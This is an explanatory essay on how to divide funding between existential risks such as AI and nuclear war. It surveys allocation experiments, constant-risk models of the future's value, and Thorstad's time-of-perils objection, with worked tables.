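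Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is zero when one disaster gets everything and about 1.10 when all three get the same. The optimal divisions had an average entropy of 0.83, about that of a 68/22/10 split, while the participants' divisions had 1.03, about that of a 50/30/20 split. Some of this evenness may come from averaging. The statistical test treats the 120 problems as its data points, which suggests that the researchers averaged the answers to each problem before measuring entropy. If so, two people who each put everything on a different disaster would be recorded as an even split between the two.

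The stronger result is about what participants paid attention to. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model to the participants' answers and, separately, to the optimal answers. In the model, a disaster gets more money if its addressability is high and less if humanity is likely to survive it anyway.

| Weight in the fitted model | Participants | Optimal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Addressability | 2.39 | 2.98 |
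| Chance of survival | 0.97 | 3.63 |

Participants gave addressability about 80% of the weight it deserved, but the chance of survival only about 27% of the weight it deserved. They understood that money should go where it achieves most, but largely missed that a given increase in the chance of survival is worth more against a disaster humanity will probably not survive. Nor did they seem to be simply adding up the probabilities, because that would have meant putting the whole budget on the most addressable disaster, which didn't match their answers.

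People did no better when the problem was presented in ways that could have made the calculation easier. In January 2024 the researchers gave the same 120 problems to new participants in two other forms. One group of 797 saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which spending the whole budget on that disaster would multiply the chance of avoiding it, such as 2.25 for a rise from 4% to 9%. This factor is enough to rank the disasters. Even so, the weight on the chance of survival fell to 0.34 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, and the correlation between the average answers and the optimal ones fell from 0.74 to 0.52 in both. The factor also seems to have confused people. Of the 1,203 people recruited for that version, 59% did not finish or failed the attention check, compared with about 34% for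 each of the other versions.

Elga and colleagues conclude that the wording made very little difference. They rely partly on t-tests that found no difference between the average allocations, but these tests could not have found one, because the three shares in every problem add up to the whole budget and so average a third however people divide the money. The correlations between the answers to the different versions (0.83 to 0.90) are better evidence that people behaved similarly. Judging by the fitted weights, the new versions may have made the answers slightly worse.

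### Comparing whole allocations

Decision-makers usually compare projects one at a time by how much risk each removes per dollar. Elga and colleagues suggest instead showing them several complete ways of dividing the budget, each with its effect on overall risk. In the ten-point example, a board would choose between survival chances of 54%, 52.25% and 50%, and its members wouldn't need to know that the probabilities multiply.

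They did not test this advice, but earlier experiments give it some support. In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) studied lotteries that pay out only if two independent requirements are both met. If the requirements have chances of 20% and 40%, the player wins 8% of the time. Raising either the 20% to 35% or the 40% to 70% would lift that to 14%, so a rational player should be indifferent between the two.

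In a study with 840 participants, one group chose which requirement to improve, and 64% picked the less likely one. A second group faced a mathematically identical choice between the two lotteries that would result from the improvements, and split evenly. In another of the studies, people who were shown the overall odds still put effort into improving the less likely requirement about five percentage points more often. Presenting the options as whole lotteries therefore seems to matter more than displaying the overall odds. However, the lotteries in the 840-person study were about equally good, so the even split shows only that the bias had gone, not whether people could have picked the better of two unequal lotteries.

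Lewis and colleagues found the opposite bias to the one in the existential-risk experiments. Their participants preferred to improve the weakest link even when improving the other requirement would have raised the overall odds more. A preference for evening things out might explain both biases. Elga and colleagues' participants could even things out by giving each disaster a similar amount of money, which leaves too little for the worst one. In the lotteries, participants had no money to divide, so they could only even out the odds. Lewis and colleagues doubt that this preference explains their results, but could not rule out that it contributed. If it does explain both biases, funders might divide an annual budget too evenly between programmes, but focus too much on the most frightening hazard when they choose a single project.

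### Risks that arrive one after another

Participants in *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* played up to 100 trials for real money. Each trial carried a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which wiped out the bonus they had built up and stopped them from earning any more. In each trial they could spend some of their earnings on protection, and every £0.02 spent halved the risk for that trial.

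The researchers calculated the best policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last trial. The price of protection, 2p per halving, is enough to work out roughly what the policy is. Extinction costs a player the money already earned plus whatever the player could expect to earn later. If that total is £1, halving a 10% risk saves 5p on average. Halving the remaining 5% saves another 2.5p, which is still more than the price, but a third halving would save only 1.25p. The player should therefore halve a 10% risk twice, halve a 5% risk once and leave a 2.5% risk alone, so that all three end up at 2.5%. A player with £3 to lose should bring all three down to 1.25%.

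Players have more to lose as the game goes on. In the first trial, a player must survive a hundred draws before collecting anything. A player who reaches the ninetieth has accumulated most of the money and has few draws left, so the best policy is to use more protection later in the game.

Participants spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and they failed to adjust their spending properly from trial to trial. As a result, they went extinct more often than they would have under the best policy. Spending in Elga and colleagues' experiments had similarly varied too little with the chance of survival. But misunderstanding the product rule is unlikely to be the main cause here. Halving a 10% risk removes five percentage points, while halving a 2.5% risk removes only 1.25, so even someone who added the risks together should have spent more on the larger one.

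### From the laboratory to real funders

The experiments are good evidence that untrained people find these problems hard even when they have all the numbers. They are weaker evidence about people who make such decisions for a living. Elga and colleagues paid their participants a flat $3 however well they divided the money, and they want to see their results replicated with policymakers. Lewis and colleagues did test 67 managers, using a hypothetical project to build part of a self-driving car, and 87% chose to improve the weaker link, so managing projects evidently gave them little protection against the bias.

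The existential-risk problems also make the chance of survival matter far more than it does on most real estimates. Their random numbers allowed survival chances as low as 1%. A funder who accepts the middle estimates for AI and nuclear war would use 95% and 99.5%, and the difference between those matters little. That funder would find it harder to judge what a grant will achieve, which participants never had to do because the researchers told them the addressability of every disaster.

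Uncertainty about how much risk the money will remove can also change the best division of a budget. In the example with a 50% AI risk and a 10% nuclear risk, suppose the money that cuts AI risk by one percentage point is equally likely to cut nuclear risk by one point or three. If the funder knew the figure was the average, two points, the best plan would be to spend $5 million on each hazard. When the figure is uncertain, that plan gives an expected survival chance of 53.6%, which is worse than spending nothing on nuclear war. If the figure is three, a third of the nuclear money is wasted because the rest already removes all the nuclear risk. The best plan under uncertainty is to spend $3.3 million on nuclear war, for an expected survival chance of 54.8%.

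Real returns also usually diminish, as Elga and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each $1 million halved the risk it was spent on. The first $3 million should then go to AI, cutting its risk from 50% to 6.25%, and the fourth million should go to nuclear war. With constant returns and equal prices, the first million for nuclear war would have been the forty-first spent. Splitting a budget is right much more often when returns diminish, so participants may have been applying a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

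The rule also applies to the world's total spending on these hazards, and few funders control more than a small part of that. Given what others already fund, a small donor should give everything to the hazard where the next dollar raises the probability of survival by the largest proportion. A donor who supports only AI safety could therefore be following the rule, even if the world as a whole should spend on both hazards.

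## What happens if the other risk returns every century?

The value of preventing a nuclear war this century depends on how long humanity would survive afterward, and therefore on the risks it meets later. An AI risk that returned every century would reduce that value more than one confined to this century, because humanity would have to survive it repeatedly rather than once.

### The constant-risk model

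Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) proposed a simple way to add up the value of later centuries, and found that reducing existential risk was valuable but not overwhelmingly so. Sittler developed the model in *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), which some bibliographies list under Adamczewski (2017). David Thorstad extended the model in *High risk, low reward* (2023).

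In the model, every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Every century carries the same risk, r, and nothing of value follows an existential catastrophe. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

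If humanity gets through this century, it gains v for the century itself and then faces the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. A project that lowers this century's risk by d makes that outcome more likely by d, so the project is worth

vd/r

A permanent cut lowers the risk from r to r − d in every century. Its value is the difference between the new future and the old one:

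v(1 − r + d)/(r − d) − v(1 − r)/r = vd/(r(r − d))

| Risk per century | Value of the future | One-point cut, this century only | One-point cut in every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 0.05v | 0.26v |
| 10% | 9v | 0.10v | 1.1v |
| 2% | 49v | 0.50v | 50v |

A percentage point is worth more when risk is low, because humanity then has more future to lose. But it is probably also harder to remove. Going from 20% to 19% eliminates a twentieth of the danger, while going from 2% to 1% eliminates half of it. Ord therefore preferred to think in relative cuts. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk lowers it by fr, and putting fr in place of d in the formula vd/r gives

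fv

The starting level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether that risk is 20% or 2%. When risk is high, there is more of it to remove but less future to save, and when risk is low, the reverse is true. In a passage that Sittler quotes, Ord adds that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes".

Even eliminating every existential risk for a hundred years would be worth only one extra century. With ten billion people alive, a century's value v is a trillion life-years, so removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth one life-year. *High risk, low reward* points out that lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

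### Adding a second hazard

Suppose now that total risk consists of AI risk and nuclear risk, r = a + n. This ignores the chance that both strike in the same century. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's nuclear risk lowers total risk by fn, so it is worth

fv × n/(a + n)

which is fv multiplied by nuclear war's share of the total. The convenient cancellation has gone. A higher AI risk shortens the future that a nuclear project can save, but it doesn't give the project any more nuclear risk to remove.

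If AI risk is 10% per century and nuclear risk is 0.1%, as in Ord's estimates, removing all nuclear risk for one century is worth 0.0099v. Without AI risk, it would be worth 1v, about a hundred times as much. Removing all AI risk for one century is worth 0.99v, compared with 1v if there were no nuclear risk, so nuclear risk barely changes the value of removing AI risk.

A 10% AI risk in a single century reduces the value of a project to reduce nuclear risk by 10%. If the AI risk recurs every century, the reduction is 99%, because humanity's expected future is much shorter. With a nuclear risk of 0.1% per century and no AI risk, humanity could expect to last about a thousand centuries. Adding a 10% AI risk in every century cuts that to about nine.

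| Estimates | AI risk | Nuclear risk | Removing nuclear risk for one century | Removing AI risk for one century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.17v | 0.83v |
| Middle | 5% | 0.5% | 0.09v | 0.91v |
| Ord (2020) | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0099v | 0.99v |
| High | 25% | 1% | 0.04v | 0.96v |

Allowing for centuries in which both hazards would strike lowers the nuclear figures a little further, from 0.0099v to 0.0089v with Ord's numbers and from 0.04v to 0.03v with the high ones. It hardly changes the AI figures.

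A recurring risk does not change the ranking of two projects that each reduce risk for one century, because the constant-risk model multiplies each project's gain in survival probability this century by the same factor, v/r. A funder can therefore compare an AI grant with a nuclear grant using only the one-century calculation. Comparing a nuclear grant with malaria nets requires more, because the value of the nuclear grant depends heavily on how long humanity would otherwise last.

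Permanent cuts interact much more strongly than temporary ones. With AI risk at 10% in every century, permanently halving a nuclear risk of 0.1% is worth about 0.05v. If AI risk were permanently zero, the same halving would double humanity's expected lifespan and be worth 1,000v, about 20,000 times as much. Eliminating the 10% AI risk would make the nuclear cut only 11% more valuable if both cuts lasted one century.

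### The cost of a life-year in biosecurity

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that a very large programme against biological catastrophes would probably cost between 10 cents and tens of dollars for each year of life saved, counting the lives of future people. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argued that this estimate is far too low because it ignores background risk.

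The programme costs $250 billion and removes 1% of biological risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three models to estimate how many catastrophes to expect per century without it. The first gave 0.005 to 0.02, the second 0.0000016 to 0.00008, and the third 0.00005 to 0.00014. They assumed that each catastrophe would deprive humanity of a million years with a population of ten billion, or 10^16 life-years. The cost per life-year is the price of the programme divided by the product of the fraction of risk removed, the expected number of catastrophes and the life-years lost in each. At the top of the first model's range, the programme averts 1% of 0.02 catastrophes, or 0.0002. That saves two trillion life-years at 12.5 cents each.

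Thorstad kept these inputs but assumed that humanity faces the same total risk of extinction every century. We can recompute the same cell for a total risk of 20%. Biological risk is 2%, so cutting it by 1% lowers total risk from 20% to 19.98%. If the cut is permanent, the expected future grows from 4 centuries to 4.005. A century contains a trillion life-years, so the programme saves about five billion of them, at $50 each. If the cut lasts only one century, the gain is 0.0002 divided by 0.2, or a thousandth of a century, which is a billion life-years at $250 each.

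| Cost per life-year | Original | Permanent cut, r = 20% | Permanent cut, r = 1% | One-century cut, r = 20% | One-century cut, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.125 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $0.25 to $0.50 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| Model 2 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $30 to $1,500 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| Model 3 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

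Two of these figures correct apparent errors in Thorstad's tables, which list $5.00 where the formula gives $0.50 and $13 where it gives $25. In the first model with a total risk of 1%, biological risk cannot exceed 1%, so the lower costs there are based on a biological risk of exactly 1%.

For comparison, Thorstad uses about $100 per life-year, which he derives from the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates for the best global health programmes. With a total risk of 20% and a cut that lasts one century, all three models give a higher cost than that. With a total risk of 1%, only the first gives a lower one. The result is less damaging by the standards of governments, many of which will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a life-year. The cost is low enough to meet that standard in every column for the first model and in most columns for the third.

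The costs for a permanent cut at 1% nearly match the original ones by coincidence, so the match doesn't show that background risk of that size is harmless. A small permanent cut of d adds about d/r² centuries, and at a risk of 1%, 1/r² is 10,000 centuries, the same million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Thorstad reads their programme as reducing risk in all periods, but their formula includes only the catastrophes averted in one century, so the one-century columns are the fairer comparison. In those columns, background risk multiplies the cost by 100 if total risk is 1% and by 2,000 if it is 20%.

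The recalculation also leaves out pandemics that humanity would survive, though Millett and Snyder-Beattie noted that much of the money spent on reducing existential risks would help against these pandemics too.

A project can also be an excellent use of money even if its value is far from astronomical. With an AI risk of 10%, removing nuclear risk for a century was worth only 0.0099v, but with ten billion people alive that is 9.9 billion life-years. At $100 per life-year, this would justify spending almost a trillion dollars.

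### How long a reduction lasts

The gap between the permanent and one-century columns comes from how long an action keeps risk down, which Muñoz Morán calls persistence in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a space shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

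To handle such cases, Muñoz Morán rebuilt the constant-risk model in years instead of centuries. A relative cut of f in one year's risk is worth f years, if humanity reaches that year. The cut in the second year is worth slightly less today, because humanity might not reach it, and so on. For a small cut that lasts P years, the total in years of value is approximately

f × [1 − (1 − r)^P]/r

where r is now the annual risk. The next table shows how many times more valuable a cut becomes as it lasts longer. The middle column follows Muñoz Morán's results for a cut of 0.01%, which correspond to a risk of 20% per century. The last column applies the same formula to a risk of 1% per century.

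| The cut lasts | Value relative to a one-year cut, 20% risk per century | Value relative to a one-year cut, 1% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 5 |
| 50 years | 47 | 50 |
| 500 years | 302 | 488 |
| 2,000 years | 443 | 1,812 |
| For ever | 449 | 9,950 |

For the first fifty years, the value of a risk reduction grows almost in proportion to how long it lasts, so a cut of 0.01% for fifty years is worth nearly as much as a cut of 0.1% for five. Later the returns diminish, and how soon they do so depends on total risk. At 20% per century, extending a reduction from 2,000 years to eternity adds almost nothing, since humanity will almost certainly be gone by then. Muñoz Morán says that an extra year is much more valuable to a one-year action than to one that already lasts a hundred years. That is true as a proportion of the action's value, but in absolute terms, at 20% risk per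 century, the later year is still worth 80% as much as the earlier one.

When background risk is low, making a risk reduction last matters more than making it larger. A project that removes 10% of all existential risk for one century is worth 0.1v. Making it ten times as effective, so that it removed all risk for the century, would raise its value to 1v, whatever the risk. Making the 10% cut permanent would raise its value to 11v if risk is 1% per century, but only to 0.56v if risk is 20%.

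The total risk from all hazards limits how much value a project on a single hazard gains from having lasting effects. A treaty that made nuclear war less likely for two thousand years would lose most of its later benefits if AI posed a high risk in each of those twenty centuries, even if the treaty held throughout.

Muñoz Morán doubts that reductions in risk often last more than fifty years, because political and technological change makes most measures less effective. Someone else might also have taken the same step later. If an action reduces risk for ten years but another group would have taken it four years later, the first group may have added only four years of protection.

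Permanently reducing the risk requires the cooperation of future generations. Thorstad describes this as a coordination problem between generations. Each generation would have to make sacrifices for safety but would bear only a tiny part of the loss if humanity ended, and no generation can punish its descendants for taking risks. A single careless century can also greatly raise the average risk. If the target were an average of one in a million per century, and this century's risk were one in ten, it would take about a hundred thousand centuries of zero risk to bring the average down to the target.

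In the manuscript that Sittler drew on, Ord argues for expecting some benefits to last, because lessons from nuclear arms control might apply to other dangers and stable institutions for dealing with new risks could be useful in every later century. Such institutions might be worth more than a one-time reduction in any single hazard, but they would have to survive for centuries, which few institutions have done.

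### Is the risk really the same every century?

If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity's chance of surviving another ten thousand years is about two in ten billion. The philosopher Nick Beckstead thinks nobody knows enough about the future to be that confident of extinction. He argues that even the chance of lasting a billion years should be at least 1%, given how little anyone knows about what people will do to protect themselves.

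Sittler doesn't find this decisive. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row to last a billion years, so a very low probability of lasting that long no longer seems so overconfident. He thinks the answer depends on where the risk comes from.

If a few causes such as great-power war and pandemics produce most of the risk, constant risk is a poor assumption, because the risk should fall over time among the futures in which humanity survives. People alive a thousand centuries after the invention of nuclear weapons would have good reason to conclude that their ancestors had dismantled the weapons or learned to control them. This reasoning resembles Ord's inference from the long survival of *Homo sapiens*.

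Assuming that the risk returns every century makes more sense if the danger comes from an endless series of new inventions. Bostrom compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball stands for an invention that destroys the civilisation that makes it. If the urn never empties, learning to live with one invention gives no protection against the next. Even a one-in-a-million risk per century would then make survival for a billion years very unlikely.

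Humanity might eventually empty the urn and reach technological maturity, a state in which it has made every major invention and survived them all. But Sittler points out that the inventions needed to get there could be dangerous enough to make this unlikely. If there were 500 of them and each carried a 1% risk, the chance of surviving them all would be about 0.7%. Risk could even rise, for instance if advanced weapons came to give attackers such an advantage that no defence was possible.

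In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord objected to the recalculation of the biosecurity programme. He accepted that a persistently high risk would reduce the benefits of near-term work from "overwhelming" to "large". But he thought it was reasonable of Millett and Snyder-Beattie to assume that humanity would last as long as a typical species, and that "risk staying high would be a more contentious assumption". He also pointed to the nautilus, a family of sea animals that has existed for about 500 million years. If humanity had even a 1-in-400 chance of lasting as long, that chance alone would make its expected lifespan more than a million years.

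The comparison with other species is the weaker part of this reply. An expected lifespan of a million years corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.01% per century, which is also Ord's estimate of the risk from natural causes alone. That figure includes no lasting danger from weapons or AI, which nautiluses have never faced. The 1-in-400 argument is stronger, because even a small probability that risk becomes very low can greatly raise the expected value of the future. Another commenter asked Ord why a lasting high risk should be the more contentious assumption, and called this question central to the disagreement.

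*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, accepts a constant risk for the sake of argument but disputes its level. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% per century. Yew-Kwang Ng, also an economist, thinks this is at least ten times too high. At 1% per century instead of 9.5%, each percentage point removed this century would be worth nearly ten times as much. This reply works for people who share the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but not for someone who puts AI risk at 25% per century and expects it to stay there.

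Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, defends the older argument from the size of the future, which could contain something like 10^52 people. But with ten billion lives per century and a constant risk of 1% per century, the expected number of future lives is about a trillion, or 10^12. An astronomical expected number requires much larger populations, much lower risk, or at least some chance of either.

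People who are very worried about existential risk usually cite high risk as the reason to act, but if the risk is high in every century, each percentage point they remove is worth less. Thorstad concludes that many people in this debate may have been arguing for the other side. Ord replied that he had made broadly the same point in *The Precipice*.

The value of nuclear projects depends heavily on whether AI risk recurs. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk this century and none afterwards, while nuclear risk stays at 0.1% in every century. Removing nuclear risk for this century is then worth 0.9v, about a hundred times what it would be worth if the same AI risk returned every century.

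## What is the time-of-perils objection?

The time-of-perils objection is that cutting existential risk today has astronomical value only if total risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there. It applies to a common way of valuing humanity's survival, which multiplies a small change in the chance of extinction by the enormous number of people who could live if humanity lasted.

### Bostrom's valuation

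The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, there is room for 10^16 future lives. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in a hundred million, is worth at least a hundred million lives.

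He calls these inputs conservative because they leave out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both, he puts the potential at 10^52 lives or more. Even if that figure had only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His inputs give a figure ten billion times larger.) From such numbers he concludes that altruists should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule maxipok.

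The multiplication is correct if the cut raises humanity's chance of lasting the whole billion years by one in a hundred million, which is Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point. Thorstad objects that this is a change in cumulative risk over ten million centuries, while people alive today mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps a few after it. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6, a slip that doesn't affect his point.) If the risk would otherwise be 20% per century, achieving that gain would mean dividing it by about 100,000 in every one of the ten million centuries.

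Suppose instead that the cut applies only to this century. Under the constant-risk formula, its value is vd/r, where v is the billion lives per century in Bostrom's scenario.

| Risk in each later century | Lives gained by cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 0.0001% | 10 million |
| None for a billion years | 100 million |

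Saving fifty lives is still a good result for such a small reduction in risk, but it is two million times less than Bostrom's figure. Even a risk of one in a million per century removes nine-tenths of the value. Bentham's Bulldog, who defends large valuations, calculates that at this risk humanity would have about a 0.0045% chance of lasting the full billion years.

Bostrom knew that his valuation depended on later risk. Three pages after the calculation, he discussed "subsequent ruination", his term for a catastrophe that happens after humanity has reached technological maturity in good condition. He wrote that estimating the value of reducing the other existential risks requires estimating how likely this is. He thought it might be very unlikely, partly because a mature civilisation would have few dangerous inventions left to make. He also described estimates of 10% to 20% for total existential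 risk this century as fairly typical. Together, these views amount to a time of perils, with high risk now and very low risk later.

### Thorstad's argument

Thorstad developed the objection in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), a working paper that became *High risk, low reward*. He grants most of his opponents' ethical views. His models assume that future people count as much as present ones, that additional good lives make the world better, and that people should choose whatever has the highest expected value. Many other critics of Bostrom's conclusion reject one of these assumptions. Thorstad wants to show that the conclusion is doubtful even if all of them are true.

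He starts from the premise that existential risk is high, a view he calls existential risk pessimism. He uses a risk of 20% per century, close to the median estimate of 19% that participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave for human extinction by 2100.

If risk stays that high, humanity's expected future is short. At 20% risk per century, that future is worth only 4v, and the risk acts like a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. A benefit due in a thousand years counts for only 11% of its full value, because that is humanity's chance of lasting that long. Some economists discount future welfare simply because it is in the future, which many philosophers consider indefensible. Thorstad points out that a pessimist can reach much the same result without that assumption, because the people who would have benefited will probably never exist.

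A short expected future limits the value of protecting it. If the risk is otherwise a constant 20% per century, cutting it by one percentage point this century is worth only 0.05v. A pessimist who thinks such a cut has astronomical value must therefore believe that the danger will end soon. Thorstad takes the name for this belief from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations invent the means to destroy themselves, and that some "safely pass through the time of perils" while others perish.

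The remaining premise is that there is no good reason to expect such a fall in risk. Thorstad considers whether growing wisdom, growing wealth or the settlement of space would cause it, and finds the arguments unconvincing. AI might also end the dangerous era, for example if a single system controlled civilisation and could manage every other risk, but he sets this possibility aside in a footnote as too difficult to treat in the same paper. This is a large omission, because AI is the main reason many people expect risk to fall. The published argument therefore gives them little reason to change their minds about whether risk will fall, though it shows how much their valuation depends on that fall.

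Thorstad also accepts that reducing existential risk may still be very worthwhile. With ten billion people alive and his benchmark of $100 per life-year, cutting risk by one percentage point would justify spending $5 trillion, even if risk never fell afterwards.

People have disagreed about how new the objection is. In the discussion below Mathers's *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025), a commenter named Trammell, who knows Thorstad well, wrote that every important argument in Thorstad's papers on the subject "was refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written". Trammell's worked example came from a different paper, about how often the long-term effects of an action outweigh its short-term ones. The mathematics of the time-of-perils objection has precedents in Ord's model and in Bostrom's remarks on subsequent ruination, but neither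 settles whether risk will fall.

### Other ways to rescue the valuation

Before turning to the time of perils, Thorstad tries three other changes to the constant-risk model. One is to measure cuts in risk in percentage points instead of as a fraction of the starting risk. This weakens pessimists' case for reducing risk, because a cut of one percentage point is worth less when risk is high.

Another option is to let centuries grow in value, as they might if populations grew or lives improved. The tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the first under linear growth, a hundred times as much under quadratic growth, and a thousand times as much under cubic growth. With constant risk, the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f rises from fv to fv/r under linear growth and to fv(2 − r)/r² under quadratic growth. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this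 century's risk.

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth raises the value at every level of risk, but by far more when the risk is low. Most of the additional value lies in distant centuries, which humanity is unlikely to reach if the risk is 20%.

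Exponential growth in value could offset the risk. If the risk is 20% per century, the expected value of the future becomes infinite if value grows by at least 25% every century for ever, or only about 0.22% a year. Thorstad replies that nothing grows exponentially for ever. If today's average income of about $12,000 grew by 2.1% a year, it would exceed $10^100 within 110 centuries. He adds that Elon Musk is over a million times richer than Thorstad but not a million times better off, so value would not grow as fast as wealth.

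Thorstad would find it harder to dismiss a large burst of growth that then stopped. In his paper on the moral mathematics, he cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the solar system could support 10^19 lives per century, a billion times as many as a century with ten billion lives. Suppose humanity reached that number in ten centuries, stayed there, and faced a 20% risk in every century. A one-percentage-point cut in risk today would then be worth about five million v, even without any later fall in risk. Thorstad's growth table doesn't cover this case, because cubic growth would take a thousand centuries to reach a billion times this century's value.

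His best reply, made in the same paper, is that populations are unlikely to expand to whatever size their resources allow, since birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. He makes a partial exception for digital minds, which people could program to want to expand. A pessimist can therefore avoid assuming that risk will fall, but only by assuming an equally speculative population explosion.

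The remaining change is to let actions today reduce risk in later centuries too. Removing all risk for ten centuries is worth exactly 10v, because it adds ten safe centuries and then leaves humanity with the same prospects as before. If risk starts at 20% per century, permanently cutting it by 90% is worth 45v, because it lowers the risk to 2% and extends the expected future from 4 centuries to 49.

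Permanently lowering risk from 20% to 0.01% would be worth far more, about 9,995v. But an action that did this would itself end the time of perils. Thorstad doubts that anything people do now could have such an effect, since it would require institutions whose successors still worked millions of years later.

### A dangerous era that ends

Thorstad models the time of perils in two phases. Total risk is r in each of N dangerous centuries, including this one. If humanity survives them all, risk drops to a residual level s and stays there.

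Surviving this century gives humanity the value of the century itself, the later dangerous centuries it manages to survive, and the safe era if it gets that far. These come to

v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r + (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

An absolute cut d raises the chance of survival by d, so the value of the cut is d times this sum. The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and is at most v/r, which is 5v at a risk of 20%. Any astronomical value must come from the part after the plus sign, which is the value of the safe era multiplied by the chance of surviving the other N − 1 dangerous centuries.

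Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous era and 0.01% per century afterwards. The cut is then worth about 10,000dv if the era lasts one century, 4,100dv if it lasts five, 149dv if it lasts twenty and 5.2dv if it lasts fifty. If the risk never falls, the cut is worth 5dv. For a cut of one percentage point, d is 0.01. The next table also varies the residual risk.

| Length of the dangerous era | Residual risk 1% | Residual risk 0.1% | Residual risk 0.01% |
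|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1.0v | 10v | 100v |
| 5 centuries | 0.44v | 4.1v | 41v |
| 20 centuries | 0.06v | 0.19v | 1.5v |
| 50 centuries | 0.05v | 0.05v | 0.05v |
| For ever | 0.05v | 0.05v | 0.05v |

The objection requires the dangerous era to be short and the residual risk to be very low. At a risk of 20% per century, each extra dangerous century lowers the chance of reaching the safe era by a fifth, so the chance halves about every three centuries. After fifty centuries it is about one in 70,000, and even a residual risk of 0.01% makes almost no difference. The residual risk matters even if the era is short. If risk is 20% this century and 1% in every later century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth one century, which is twenty times its value at a constant 20% but far from astronomical.

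*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life would follow, the person should try hard to survive the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Summaries of the hypothesis often make it sound less demanding than it is. Harris, in *Summary*, describes it as a dangerous period of less than 50 centuries followed by a risk of less than 1% per century, with each century more valuable than the last. In the two-phase model, if a period barely met the limits on length and later risk, the value of a cut in risk would still be 0.05v, the same as if the danger never ended. Thorstad makes an error in the same direction. In the text, he puts the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk at 160 centuries when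 the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the residual risk is 0.1%, but his formula and table both give 16.

### When does a higher risk make mitigation less valuable?

Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) describes the argument as reversing the usual assumption that pessimism strengthens the case for action. In the two-phase model, whether this reversal happens depends on how long the danger lasts. The next table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the residual risk is 0.01%.

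| Length of the dangerous era | Risk of 2% per century | Risk of 20% | Risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20v | 200v | 500v |
| 5 centuries | 18v | 82v | 31v |
| 20 centuries | 14v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If the danger ends with this century, work to reduce the risk is more valuable when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a 50% risk saves five percentage points, while removing a tenth of a 2% risk saves only 0.2, and the future at stake is the same in both cases. If the danger lasts for twenty centuries, the same work is worth much less at a risk of 50% per century than at 2%, because at 50% humanity would probably die out in one of the other nineteen centuries anyway. For an era of N centuries, a given relative cut in this century's risk is worth most when the risk is about 1/N per century.

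Ord's 2020 estimate of 1 in 6 covers one century. For someone who shares it, Thorstad's reversal applies only if they expect the danger to last for more than about six centuries. A person can accept the estimate, believe that risk will be tiny by 2200, and consistently hold that the high risk is a reason to act.

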